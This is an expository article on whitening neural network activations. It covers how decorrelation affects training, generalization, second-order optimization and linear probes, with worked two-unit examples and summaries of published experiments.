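# How decorrelating internal activations changes what training learns and what probes find

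## What decorrelating activations means and when it can matter

Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between the coordinates of a dataset and gives every direction in it the same variance. Statisticians have long used it to prepare data for analysis. Machine learning researchers also apply it to the activations of neural networks, which are the numbers that a network's units produce for a given input. Without whitening, the activations of different units are usually correlated, and a few directions usually account for most of the variance.

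Removing those correlations has sped up training in some experiments and severely harmed it in others. It also matters for linear probes, one of the most common tools for reading a network's internals. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some property of the input, such as whether a text is hostile. Such probes are moving towards everyday use, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs for Google's language models. When the units under a probe are strongly correlated, its weights depend on those correlations as well as on the property. Whitening the activations first may improve the probe, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the researcher fits it. A layer with two units is enough to show why.

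### Covariance in a two-unit layer

When we run many inputs through a network and record the activations of one layer, each input gives a vector with one coordinate per unit, which means thousands of coordinates in a large language model. The covariance matrix of these vectors is a square table with one row and one column per unit. The entry for units *i* and *j* is the product of the two units' deviations from their own means, averaged over all the inputs. The diagonal entries are the units' variances. Off the diagonal, a positive entry means that two units tend to be high together, and a negative entry means that one tends to be high when the other is low.

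In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) illustrates covariance with a hypothetical model that has one unit for gender and another for income level. The covariance between these units might well be large. In practice, researchers don't know the true covariances and estimate them from a sample. Feucht drew 800 points from a distribution whose two coordinates had a true covariance of −0.8 and estimated it at about −0.88.

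Suppose now that a layer has two units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance between them is 0.8:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Because both variances are 1, the covariance of 0.8 is also the correlation between the units. A plot of the activations would show a narrow ellipse stretched along the 45-degree line, where the two units have equal activations.

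The eigenvectors of Σ are the axes of that ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Multiplying Σ by the vector (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), which is 1.8 times the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Of the total variance of 2, 90% is in the direction where the units agree and 10% is in the direction where they differ. A real layer has as many eigenvalues as units, and each is still the variance along its eigenvector. A property that shows up mainly in the *difference* between the two units is in a low-variance direction, and much of the interest in whitening comes from such properties.

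### Standardization and whitening

The simplest way to put coordinates on the same scale is to standardize them, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This changes nothing in the two-unit layer, because the means are already 0 and the variances already 1. The correlation is still 0.8, and the larger eigenvalue is still nine times the smaller.

*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) treats whitening as a generalization of standardization that also removes correlations. The two operations differ more as units become more correlated. If two units have a correlation of 0.99, their covariance matrix after standardization still has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, a ratio of 199. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) makes the same observation about layers whose units are almost perfectly correlated.

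Whitening multiplies each activation vector *x* by a matrix *W*, chosen so that the covariance of the result *z* = *Wx* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. More than one matrix does this. PCA (principal component analysis) whitening rotates the data so that the eigenvectors become the axes, then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are √1.8 and √0.2, so the scaling factors are about 0.75 and 2.24. This shrinks the long axis of the ellipse and stretches the short one, making the cloud round. The new coordinates no longer correspond to individual units, because one is a rescaled sum of the two units' activations and the other is a rescaled difference.

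ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") adds a third step, a rotation back to the original axes. With *U* for the matrix of eigenvectors and Λ for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the two recipes are

$$W_{\text{PCA}}=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{T},\qquad W_{\text{ZCA}}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{T}=\Sigma^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.49 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 1.49\end{pmatrix}$$

In the two-unit layer, ZCA whitening makes each new coordinate 1.49 times its own unit's activation minus 0.75 times the other's, so each coordinate still corresponds to one unit, with part of what the two units share removed. Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitening transformations, ZCA moves the data least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and whitened vectors. Here that average is 0.42, against 1.47 for PCA whitening even with the most favorable choice of signs for the eigenvectors.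 PCA whitening has the advantage of packing as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates.

Another recipe, Cholesky whitening, can leave the second unit unchanged and replace the first with the part of it that the second doesn't predict. It subtracts 0.8 times the second unit from the first, then divides the result by 0.6 to bring the variance back to 1.

The table shows where two activation vectors end up under each transformation. Both start with a length of 1.41.

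| Transformation | (1, 1) becomes | (1, −1) becomes | Lengths afterwards | Correlation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standardization | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 and 1.41 | 0.8 |
| PCA whitening | (1.05, 0) | (0, 3.16) | 1.05 and 3.16 | 0 |
| ZCA whitening | (0.75, 0.75) | (2.24, −2.24) | 1.05 and 3.16 | 0 |
| Cholesky whitening | (0.33, 1) | (3, −1) | 1.05 and 3.16 | 0 |

Different whitening methods produce different coordinates but the same lengths and angles, because the methods differ only by a rotation or reflection. White data form a round cloud, which stays round when rotated. If *z* has covariance *I* and *Q* is a rotation matrix, then *Qz* has covariance *QIQ*ᵀ = *QQ*ᵀ = *I*. Kessy and colleagues show that every whitening matrix is Σ^(−1/2) followed by some rotation or reflection, so there are infinitely many. A method that uses only lengths and angles therefore gives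 the same result on PCA-whitened and ZCA-whitened data. A method that works on single coordinates may not, and PCA whitening causes trouble when a network recomputes it for every small batch of training data.

Covariance can't determine which rotation of whitened data to use. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, the paper that gave ZCA its name, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) whitened 17,595 small patches from photographs of trees and leaves. They then trained a network to make its outputs statistically independent, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. After whitening, the network had roughly a rotation left to learn. It learned filters that respond to short edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. On the same patches, PCA gave wave patterns that spread over the whole patch, and ZCA gave a filter centered on a single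 pixel. The outputs are uncorrelated in all three cases.

### Linear probes and the fit that whitening cannot change

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They froze a layer's activations *h* and fitted a linear classifier to them, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* here holds the probe's weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They fitted the probes separately so as not to influence the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

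Later work applied probes to language models and to any property for which researchers have labels. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) lists ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and logistic regression as common choices. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* handles a whole passage of text by computing a weighted sum at every token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging the results.

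An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses. In Alain and Bengio's first experiment, for example, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small handwritten-digit network that had random weights and no training.

Whitening meets the linear probe in a short piece of algebra. A probe's score for an activation vector is *w·x* + *b*. If *z* = *Wx*, with *W* now the whitening matrix again, and if *W* has an inverse, then *x* = *W*⁻¹*z*, and so

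$$w\cdot x+b=(W^{-T}w)\cdot z+b$$

where *W*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Every linear formula on the original activations has an exact twin on the whitened ones, and the reverse holds too. Take the probe that subtracts the second unit from the first, with weights (1, −1). On the vector (1, −1) its score is 2. ZCA whitening turns that vector into (2.24, −2.24), and the twin probe has weights (0.447, −0.447), so the score is again 2.

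Suppose a researcher fits a probe by minimizing a loss with no penalty on the weights, so that the loss depends only on the scores and the labels. The same scores can be produced in both coordinate systems, so the lowest achievable loss is the same. If only one formula achieves it, the probes fitted before and after whitening make identical predictions on every input, including new ones. *Whitening and second order optimization both destroy information about the dataset* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) states this result for linear models with fewer coordinates than training examples.

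Whitening does change a probe's weights, which can mislead anyone who compares their directions. For example, a probe that reads only the first unit has weights (1, 0). The probe that computes the same function on ZCA-whitened activations has weights of about (0.89, 0.45), which point 27 degrees away from the original. To compare the two properly, one has to convert the second set of weights back to the original coordinates by multiplying it by *W*ᵀ.

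Probing often violates the conditions of this result, which requires a unique optimum. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but several solutions can still tie for the best. With 4,000 coordinates and 500 labeled examples, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well but disagree about new data, and the choice of coordinates can affect which one the fitting procedure finds. Logistic regression can also lack a finite optimum. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

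The map also has to be invertible. If some combination of units never varies, its eigenvalue is zero and whitening has nothing to rescale. Wadia and colleagues therefore define whitening so that zero eigenvalues stay at zero. Feucht suggests treating very small eigenvalues as zero too, which does discard information, because a probe can no longer read those directions.

When all the conditions hold, a probe trained on whitened activations cannot outperform the same probe trained on unwhitened ones. If the two perform differently in an experiment, it makes sense to check which condition failed.

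### Where whitening still makes a difference

There are five places to look.

- Gradient descent on a linear model fits high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones, as Wadia and colleagues show, so a model that stops training early gives different predictions once whitening has evened out the variances.
- A penalty on large weights, like the one in ridge regression, puts a different price on the same function before and after whitening.
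- Measures based on angles or distances, such as cosine similarity or nearest neighbors, change because whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others.
- A nonlinear or sparse reader, for instance one that sets negative coordinates to zero or one that rebuilds each activation vector from a handful of features, can give different results when the axes or the scales change.
- Whitening uses an *estimated* covariance matrix, and it multiplies most strongly along the directions with the smallest estimated variance, where a small absolute error does the most damage.

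Several of these can operate at once. A ridge probe fit on a few hundred examples, with covariance estimated from the same examples, involves at least the penalty and the estimation error. If its accuracy improves, a researcher cannot tell from that alone which of them was responsible.

### Correlation between coordinates and correlation over time

The correlations discussed so far are between coordinates of the same activation vector. In sequential data, successive observations can also be correlated. For example, a unit's activation may stay high for a whole paragraph of text, so its value at one word predicts its value at the next.

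Shuffling the order of the observations leaves the covariance matrix of the coordinates unchanged but removes the correlation over time. Whitening the coordinates therefore does not, in general, remove correlation over time. Removing it requires a filter that combines values from different moments. For example, if each value equals 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise, subtracting 0.8 times the previous value leaves only the noise. Econometricians call such filtering prewhitening.

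The two kinds of correlation interact when a researcher estimates a layer's covariance. A thousand consecutive words from one document usually give a less accurate estimate than one word from each of a thousand documents, because neighboring words partly repeat the same information. A researcher who counts the consecutive words as a thousand independent observations will trust the estimated eigenvalues too much.

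The distinction is easier to miss in images, because the coordinates are pixels, which are ordered in space. Decorrelating the pixels of natural photographs also flattens their frequency spectrum. The term "whitening" comes from an analogy with white light, which has roughly equal power at all visible frequencies.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of the early thinking about decorrelation concerned the eye. Neighboring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, and so do successive moments, so transmitting each point separately is wasteful. The human retina has about a hundred million light receptors but only about a million nerve fibers leading out of it, according to a 2022 review, *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays reduce redundancy.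 Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, turned this into a quantitative theory in which the retina whitens its input, but only up to a point, because full whitening would amplify noise along with the signal.

Recent recordings support the theory for some cells and not for others. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) showed isolated marmoset retinas videos made by moving photographs along the recorded paths of marmosets' eyes. Neighboring cells of one type, the OFF midget cells, had largely decorrelated responses, but the responses of neighboring ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the light falling on them. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since the ON parasol cells were also the most reliable of the four types recorded. A 2026 study of the cells' spatial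 filters, *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found at most 13% of full whitening in ON parasol cells and no significant whitening in three other types. Whitening is therefore at best a partial account of what the retina does, though it can still be useful as an engineering technique.

In machine learning, decorrelation began as a way of preparing inputs. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) credits *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) with the observations that networks train faster on whitened inputs and that rescaling each input separately helps even if the inputs stay correlated. Each layer of a deep network receives inputs from the layer below, so Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that whitening every layer's inputs should help too.

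They then decided against full whitening, which they judged to require a lot of computation and not to be differentiable everywhere. It would have involved computing each layer's covariance matrix and its inverse square root, along with the derivatives of both. Networks also train on small batches, which often have fewer examples than the layer has units, and the estimated covariance matrix then has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Batch normalization therefore standardizes each unit separately within the batch and lets the network learn a new scale and offset for it. This was enough for an image classifier to match its earlier accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, and the method became widely used. But it operates on one unit at a time, so two units with a correlation of 0.8 before normalization have a correlation of the same strength afterward.

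## Whitening the data before training

Ioffe and Szegedy gave up full whitening inside the network because it took too much computation. Whitening the raw inputs once, before training, avoids most of that computation and usually makes training faster. But it can leave a network less accurate on new examples, and in an extreme case no better than guessing.

The main theoretical account of this damage appeared in a 2020 preprint whose title ended in "can make generalization impossible", where generalization means doing well on examples outside the training set. Even there, Wadia and colleagues limited the strongest claim to datasets with at least as many features as examples. The published version, *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021), claims only that the two techniques "can reduce or prevent generalization".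 The new title is also more accurate, because a second-order optimizer never alters the dataset, and anyone who keeps an invertible whitening matrix can reverse the whitening. Both techniques reduce how much of the information training can use.

### What a dense first layer can learn from its inputs

Suppose a training set has *n* examples with *d* features each, such as the color values of an image's pixels. With the examples as the columns of a matrix *X*, two tables summarize the data:

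$$F=XX^{T},\qquad K=X^{T}X$$

*F* has a row and a column for each feature, and is the covariance matrix apart from centering and a factor of *n*. *K* has a row and a column for each example. Its entry for examples *i* and *j* is their dot product, which measures how similar they are.

Wadia and colleagues consider any network whose first layer is dense, which means that every unit has its own weight for every feature. The layer computes *Z* = *WX*, and the argument puts no restriction on what the network does with *Z* afterwards. The loss depends on *W* only through *Z*, so its gradient with respect to *W* is *GX*ᵀ, where *G* is the gradient with respect to *Z*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is therefore

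$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,G_tX^{T}$$

and multiplying both sides by *X* shows how the activations change:

$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t-\eta\,G_tK$$

The inputs now appear only through *K*. The deeper layers receive only *Z*, so they add no other way for the inputs to affect the weights.

The starting point, *Z*₀ = *W*₀*X*, still depends on *X* directly, so the proof needs the initial weights to be isotropic, meaning that their random distribution is the same in every direction. Independent normal draws with equal variance meet this condition. Rotating all the inputs then does not change the distribution of *Z*₀. Since dot products fix a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection, that distribution depends only on *K*. By induction, the same holds after every later step. Two training sets with the same *K* and the same labels therefore lead to the same distribution of deeper weights, whatever the loss function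 and the architecture above the first layer.

For a test example *x*, each step changes the first-layer activations by −η*GX*ᵀ*x*. Predictions on new data thus also depend on the dot products between the test example and the training examples.

### What whitening leaves of K

*F* and *K* have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and whitening sets them all to 1. If there are no more examples than features, and no example is a linear combination of the others, then *K* has no zero eigenvalues. All its eigenvalues are therefore 1, and because *K* is symmetric, it is the identity.

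The two-feature examples (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 4 and a squared length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. ZCA whitening without centering turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0. Doing the same to a thousand photographs with 3,072 color values each also makes the dot product of every pair 0, so two pictures of the same frog become as dissimilar as a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck.

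How much this hurts depends on which examples the researcher used to compute the whitening matrix. If they included the test examples, and the training and test examples together number no more than the features, whitening puts every test example at right angles to every training example. All the dot products in *X*ᵀ*x* are then zero, so training never moves the test example's first-layer activations from their random initial values, and test accuracy stays at chance.

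More often, researchers compute the matrix from the training examples alone. Test examples then keep some nonzero dot products with the training examples, and (with hats for whitened data) their activations follow

$$z(t)=z(0)+\big(Z(t)-Z(0)\big)\hat{X}^{T}\hat{x}$$

The last factor contains the coefficients that best express the test example as a combination of training examples. In the small example, the test vector (1.5, 1.5) lies halfway between the two training vectors, so its coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) and its activations change by half of the first training example's change plus half of the second's. Wadia and colleagues show that structure in the inputs can help such a network generalize only through this interpolation. The deeper weights, which are most of the weights in a realistic network, depend on the training data only through the labels.

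With more examples than features, whitening removes only part of what *K* contains. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to specify everything the network can use. The count is *nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2 without whitening and at most (*n* − *d*)*d* with it. For 3,072 features and 4,000 examples, whitening cuts the count from 7.6 million to 2.9 million. With 50,000 examples, the count falls from 148.9 million to 144.2 million, only 3%, so they expect little harm when examples far outnumber features. But the count doesn't measure how useful the removed numbers are. There are *d*(*d* + 1)/2 of them, as many as the distinct entries in a covariance matrix.

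### Learning the strong directions first

A linear model helps explain what those entries were good for. Suppose it predicts a label from a weighted sum of the features and minimizes squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along an eigenvector of *F* with eigenvalue λ, the weight moves from its initial value *w*(0) towards the best-fitting value *w*\* according to

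$$w(t)=e^{-\lambda t}\,w(0)+\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)w^{*}$$

If the weights start at zero, then by time *t* the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of the final weight in a direction with eigenvalue λ. The two-unit layer has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so at *t* = 1 the model has learned about 83% of the final weight in the high-variance direction and 18% in the low-variance one. After whitening, both eigenvalues are 1, and the model has learned about 63% in each direction at *t* = 1.

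Suppose the high-variance direction carries the signal and the low-variance direction carries only noise, so any weight the model fits to the noise is a mistake. If we stop unwhitened training once the model has learned 95% of the signal, at *t* ≈ 1.7, it has learned 28% of the mistake. A model trained on whitened data until it has learned 95% of the signal has also learned 95% of the mistake. Real data may have hundreds of weak, noisy directions, and the mistakes from all of them add up.

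Early stopping, the common practice of keeping the weights from when error on held-out examples was lowest, can do very little for a whitened linear model. If the weights start at zero, then at any point in training they have all covered the same fraction of the distance to their final values, so the predictions are a scaled-down copy of the final ones. A classifier that picks the class with the highest score would pick the same class for each example throughout training.

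When the signal is in the low-variance direction, unwhitened training takes until *t* ≈ 15 to learn 95% of it, and by then the model has completely fitted the noise in the high-variance direction. A whitened model learns the same share of the signal by *t* ≈ 3 and has fitted slightly less of the noise by that point. Whitening removes gradient descent's bias toward high-variance directions, whether or not that bias suits the task.

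### Newton's method as whitening

Some optimizers have the same effect on unwhitened data. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Researchers call any such multiplication preconditioning. For a linear model with squared error the Hessian is *F*, so a Newton step is

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,(WX-Y)X^{T}F^{-1}$$

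where *Y* holds the labels. Compare an ordinary gradient step on whitened data *F*^(−1/2)*X*, with weights *V*:

$$V\leftarrow V-\eta\,(VF^{-1/2}X-Y)X^{T}F^{-1/2}$$

The weights *V* on whitened data compute the same function as *W* = *VF*^(−1/2) on raw data. Multiplying the update to *V* by *F*^(−1/2) gives the update to *W*. If the two models start from the same function, they therefore make identical predictions at every step.

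The match is exact only for linear models. However, very wide networks behave almost linearly in their parameters, and Wadia and colleagues extend the argument to them by replacing the number of features with the number of parameters. Large image classifiers often have more parameters than training examples, so the extreme case of the theory is common among them.

### Experiments on small photographs

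Wadia and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image. For the linear model, they first passed the images through an untrained convolutional network to get 512 features, then trained on between 128 and 5,120 examples. Whitening made the model reach its best test error sooner, but that error was higher than the best error without whitening at every training-set size for which they plotted error over time. With long enough training, the results with and without whitening became indistinguishable, as the theory predicts. Newton's method on raw data matched gradient flow on whitened data. Computing the whitening matrix from all 60,000 images helped slightly but didn't eliminate the difference, so poor covariance estimates can't have been the main problem.

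The second model, a multilayer perceptron (a network made only of dense layers) with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, satisfies the theorem's conditions. When the whitening matrix was computed from training and test images together, accuracy stayed at chance until the number of images exceeded 3,072, and then began to recover. A similar network for handwritten digits began to recover at 276 images, because those images vary in only about 276 independent directions. For the perceptron on CIFAR-10, a gap of about 20% between whitened and unwhitened training persisted even with about ten times as many examples as features, which is more harm than the counting argument would suggest. Early stopping can't explain the gap, because every network trained until it classified 99.9% of its training examples correctly. However, whitening cut the number of passes through the data by up to a factor of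 a hundred.

A convolutional network breaks the theorem's first condition because its first layer applies the same small filters all over the image. Wadia and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, Wide ResNet 28-10, on 10 to 40,960 images, whitened with a matrix computed from the training images alone. Whitening still hurt performance, but the recovery began before 3,072 images, and some gap remained beyond that point. They suggest that the architecture already builds in some information about how images vary, which would make up for part of the loss. They used only two random seeds per training-set size.

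They also trained a smaller convolutional network with Gauss–Newton, a second-order method that replaces the Hessian with an approximation. This approximation keeps the curvature of the loss function but, as *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) explains, drops the curvature of the model. Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps that gradient descent needed. It ended with a lower training loss than gradient descent but a higher test loss.

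A weaker version did better. With *B* for the Gauss–Newton matrix, Wadia and colleagues multiplied the gradient by

$$\big((1-\lambda)B+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

where λ is now a setting between 0 (pure Gauss–Newton) and 1 (gradient descent). Directions in which *B* has an eigenvalue well above λ/(1 − λ) get roughly the Gauss–Newton treatment, and the rest get roughly ordinary gradient descent. At intermediate settings the network trained faster than with gradient descent and had a *lower* test loss. Wadia and colleagues conclude that regularized second-order methods can be a good trade, and that losing the information in the leading directions probably helped on this dataset.

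### Whitening only the strong directions

Later work on whitened images fits the same pattern. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), full ZCA whitening harmed both ordinary networks and kernel methods, which predict from a fixed table of similarities between inputs and can stand in for infinitely wide networks. Regularized whitening improved both. It raised one convolutional kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.6% to 83.2%, but it didn't help a fully connected kernel, the type most similar to the perceptron, which scored 59.9% without whitening and 59.7% with it.

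Regularized ZCA adds a constant to every eigenvalue before taking the inverse square root. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) sets this constant to ε times the average eigenvalue, with ε = 0.1 for some kernels and ε = 3 for another. In the two-unit layer, where the larger variance is nine times the smaller, ε = 0.1 reduces the ratio to 1.4, while ε = 3 reduces it only to 6. Some successes of "whitening" therefore come from a transformation that preserves much of the original difference in variance.

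In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) partially whitened CIFAR-10 images for a perceptron whose loss curvature they were studying. They consider full whitening generally detrimental because it can amplify noise, so they equalized only the 100 strongest of the 3,072 directions, which account for 90% of the variance. The other 2,972 kept much smaller variances. Test accuracy was 52.7%, against 53.3% on unwhitened images, and the network exceeded 51% after three passes through the data instead of five. This perceptron was smaller than the one that lost about 20%, and the training differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable. They do suggest that most of the harm comes from boosting the weak directions.

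### When the signal is weak

Whether boosting weak directions helps generalization depends on where the signal is. In *When does preconditioning help or hurt generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2021) analyzed linear regression with more weights than examples. They found that gradient descent generalizes better without preconditioning when the labels are clean, the model is well specified or the signal is aligned with the data's strong directions. In other conditions, preconditioning can generalize better, even with noisy labels. This doesn't contradict the early-stopping argument, because their analysis concerns fully trained models and a preconditioner based on the true distribution of the data, not on the training sample.

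*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) extended the theorem about *K* to preconditioned training. Multiplying the first layer's gradient by *F*ᵖ replaces *K* with *X*ᵀ*F*ᵖ*X* and changes each eigenvalue λ to λ^(*p*+1). Gradient descent corresponds to *p* = 0 and whitening to *p* = −1. Setting *p* = −2 reverses the order of the eigenvalues, so 1.8 and 0.2 become 0.56 and 5.

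Yoshida and Nitanda tested this on artificial data with ten features, 200 training examples and noisy labels. Test error was lowest with *p* near 0 when only the strongest direction carried the signal. When only the weakest direction did, lower values of *p* gave lower error, and whitening beat gradient descent. They therefore disagree with the general warning against whitening, arguing that it mostly discards the strengths of the directions, and that these can mislead. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that whitening can help when the data change after training.

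Another of their experiments resembles probing. They trained a network on one task, froze its first layer and fitted only the second layer to a new task, whose signal was at the opposite end of the variance spectrum from the first task's. Error on the new task was lowest with *p* = −1, whether the first task had used a strong or a weak direction. So whitening can be the wrong choice for the current task and still produce features that suit a later, unknown task.

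### Exact second-order training in larger networks

Most tests of second-order methods in large networks rely on approximations, which makes the methods' failures hard to interpret. In *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*, Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using networks whose layers can each be run backwards, which makes the exact Gauss–Newton step efficient to compute. Their largest network had 147 million parameters. On a fixed set of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, Gauss–Newton lowered the training loss much faster than SGD (gradient descent on random batches of data) or Adam (an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately).

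On the full dataset, in batches of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton made good early progress and then stalled on both training and test loss. Each update fitted the current batch very closely but helped little on the others. Every batch had far fewer examples than the network had parameters, the condition under which the theory predicts the most damage. Smaller learning rates and weight penalties didn't help. Buffelli and colleagues attribute the failure to features that barely changed from their random initial state. That can't be the whole explanation, because features also changed little under SGD, which eventually overtook Gauss–Newton.

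Results are more favorable in language model pretraining. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* measured how few training steps full Gauss–Newton needs, and *Error whitening* (2026) describes the gains as large, even over SOAP and Muon, two optimizers that approximate second-order methods. A language model typically sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so faster progress on the training loss is largely progress on new text, and the model is less likely to overfit in the way that hurt the image classifiers.

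### Language models and the probes fitted to them

Language models break several of the theorem's assumptions. They first look up a vector for each token, using the same table at every position, so no dense layer covers the whole input. They usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer, whose steps, unlike those of plain gradient descent, change when the inputs are rotated. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, which are not isotropic. And pretraining uses far more tokens than any layer has dimensions, where Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to matter least.

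A linear probe meets the theorem's conditions much more closely than the model it probes does. Its inputs are frozen activations, its only layer is dense, and its weights can start at zero, which counts as an isotropic initialization. If a researcher trains it by gradient descent, all the conditions hold. Probing datasets are also often small compared with the number of activation dimensions.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, ran something close to this test. They whitened sentence embeddings (vectors that summarize a sentence's activations) from eight models and trained a classifier with no hidden layers on them. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives results for three of the models on two sets of reviews, CR and MR, ordered by the number of examples per embedding dimension.

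| Embeddings and dataset | Examples per dimension | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, CR | 0.9 | 90.4% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI, CR | 2.5 | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| LLaMA, MR | 2.6 | 87.1% | 75.9% |
| BERT, CR | 4.9 | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| OpenAI, MR | 6.9 | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| BERT, MR | 13.9 | 81.0% | 78.8% |

The loss shrinks from 30 points to 2 as examples become more plentiful, much as the theory predicts. This is not a strict test, because the models differ in other ways and the classifier's optimizer, RMSprop, scales each weight separately, as Adam does. Forooghi and colleagues recommend against whitening for classification altogether. Judging by these figures, whitening calls for the most caution when examples are scarce and the whitening matrix is computed from those same examples. A researcher with few labels can often collect many more unlabeled activations and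 compute the matrix from those. The dot products between labeled examples then no longer have to be exactly zero, although the same remedy recovered only a little of the loss in the linear experiment on CIFAR-10.

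## Whitening layers during training

Whitening the raw inputs doesn't keep activations decorrelated in deeper layers, because each layer mixes its inputs and makes its outputs correlated again. Ioffe and Szegedy had originally planned to whiten activations but settled for standardizing them. Three years later, Huang and colleagues returned to that plan in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* and built a layer that whitens activations during training. Later methods need less computation and are more stable, but they all had to deal with the problems this first one had.

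### How the layer works

For each batch of training examples, the layer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its inputs. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that no eigenvalue is zero, and then outputs

$$\hat{x}_i=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x_i-\mu)$$

The layer applies ZCA whitening using the covariance of the current batch. As in batch normalization, the network can then learn a new scale and offset for each unit. In a convolutional network, every position in an image counts as a separate example. A batch of 64 images with 32 × 32 positions each supplies 65,536 vectors, which is far more data per dimension than in the cases where whitening the inputs ruined accuracy.

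The mean and the whitening matrix, Σ^(−1/2), depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the gradient has to account for how they change with those weights. Suppose the gradient were computed with Σ^(−1/2) held constant, and it indicated that the loss would fall if activations grew by 10% in some direction. After the update, whitening with the new covariance would shrink that direction back to its old size. The loss would stay the same and the weights could keep growing. A gradient backpropagated through the inverse square root correctly reflects that such rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. An earlier method, Natural Neural Networks, treated the whitening matrix as a constant and recomputed it only at intervals, which Huang and colleagues say can make training diverge.

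Their gradient calculation uses the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ and contains the factor 1/(σᵢ − σⱼ) for each pair of eigenvalues. This factor becomes very large when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The function Σ^(−1/2) is smooth at such points, so the problem comes from the method of calculation, and later versions avoided it.

A trained network may have to process one input at a time, and a covariance can't be computed from a single input. The layer therefore keeps running averages of the mean and the whitening matrix during training and applies those afterwards, which makes it a fixed linear map.

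### Why PCA whitening failed

PCA whitening sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, and the order can change from one batch to the next. For example, suppose two units each have variance 1 and almost no correlation. If their covariance in one batch is 0.1, the direction (1, 1), along which both units increase together, has an eigenvalue of 1.1 and comes first. If the covariance is −0.1 in the next batch, that direction has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and comes second. PCA whitening therefore turns the activation vector (1, 1) into (1.35, 0) in the first batch and (0, 1.49) in the second. The next layer has a separate weight for each coordinate, so its output for the same activation vector can change sharply between batches.

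Huang and colleagues call this problem stochastic axis swapping. ZCA whitening avoids it because rotating back to the original axes cancels the effect of the ordering. In the example, ZCA gives (0.95, 0.95) and then (1.05, 1.05).

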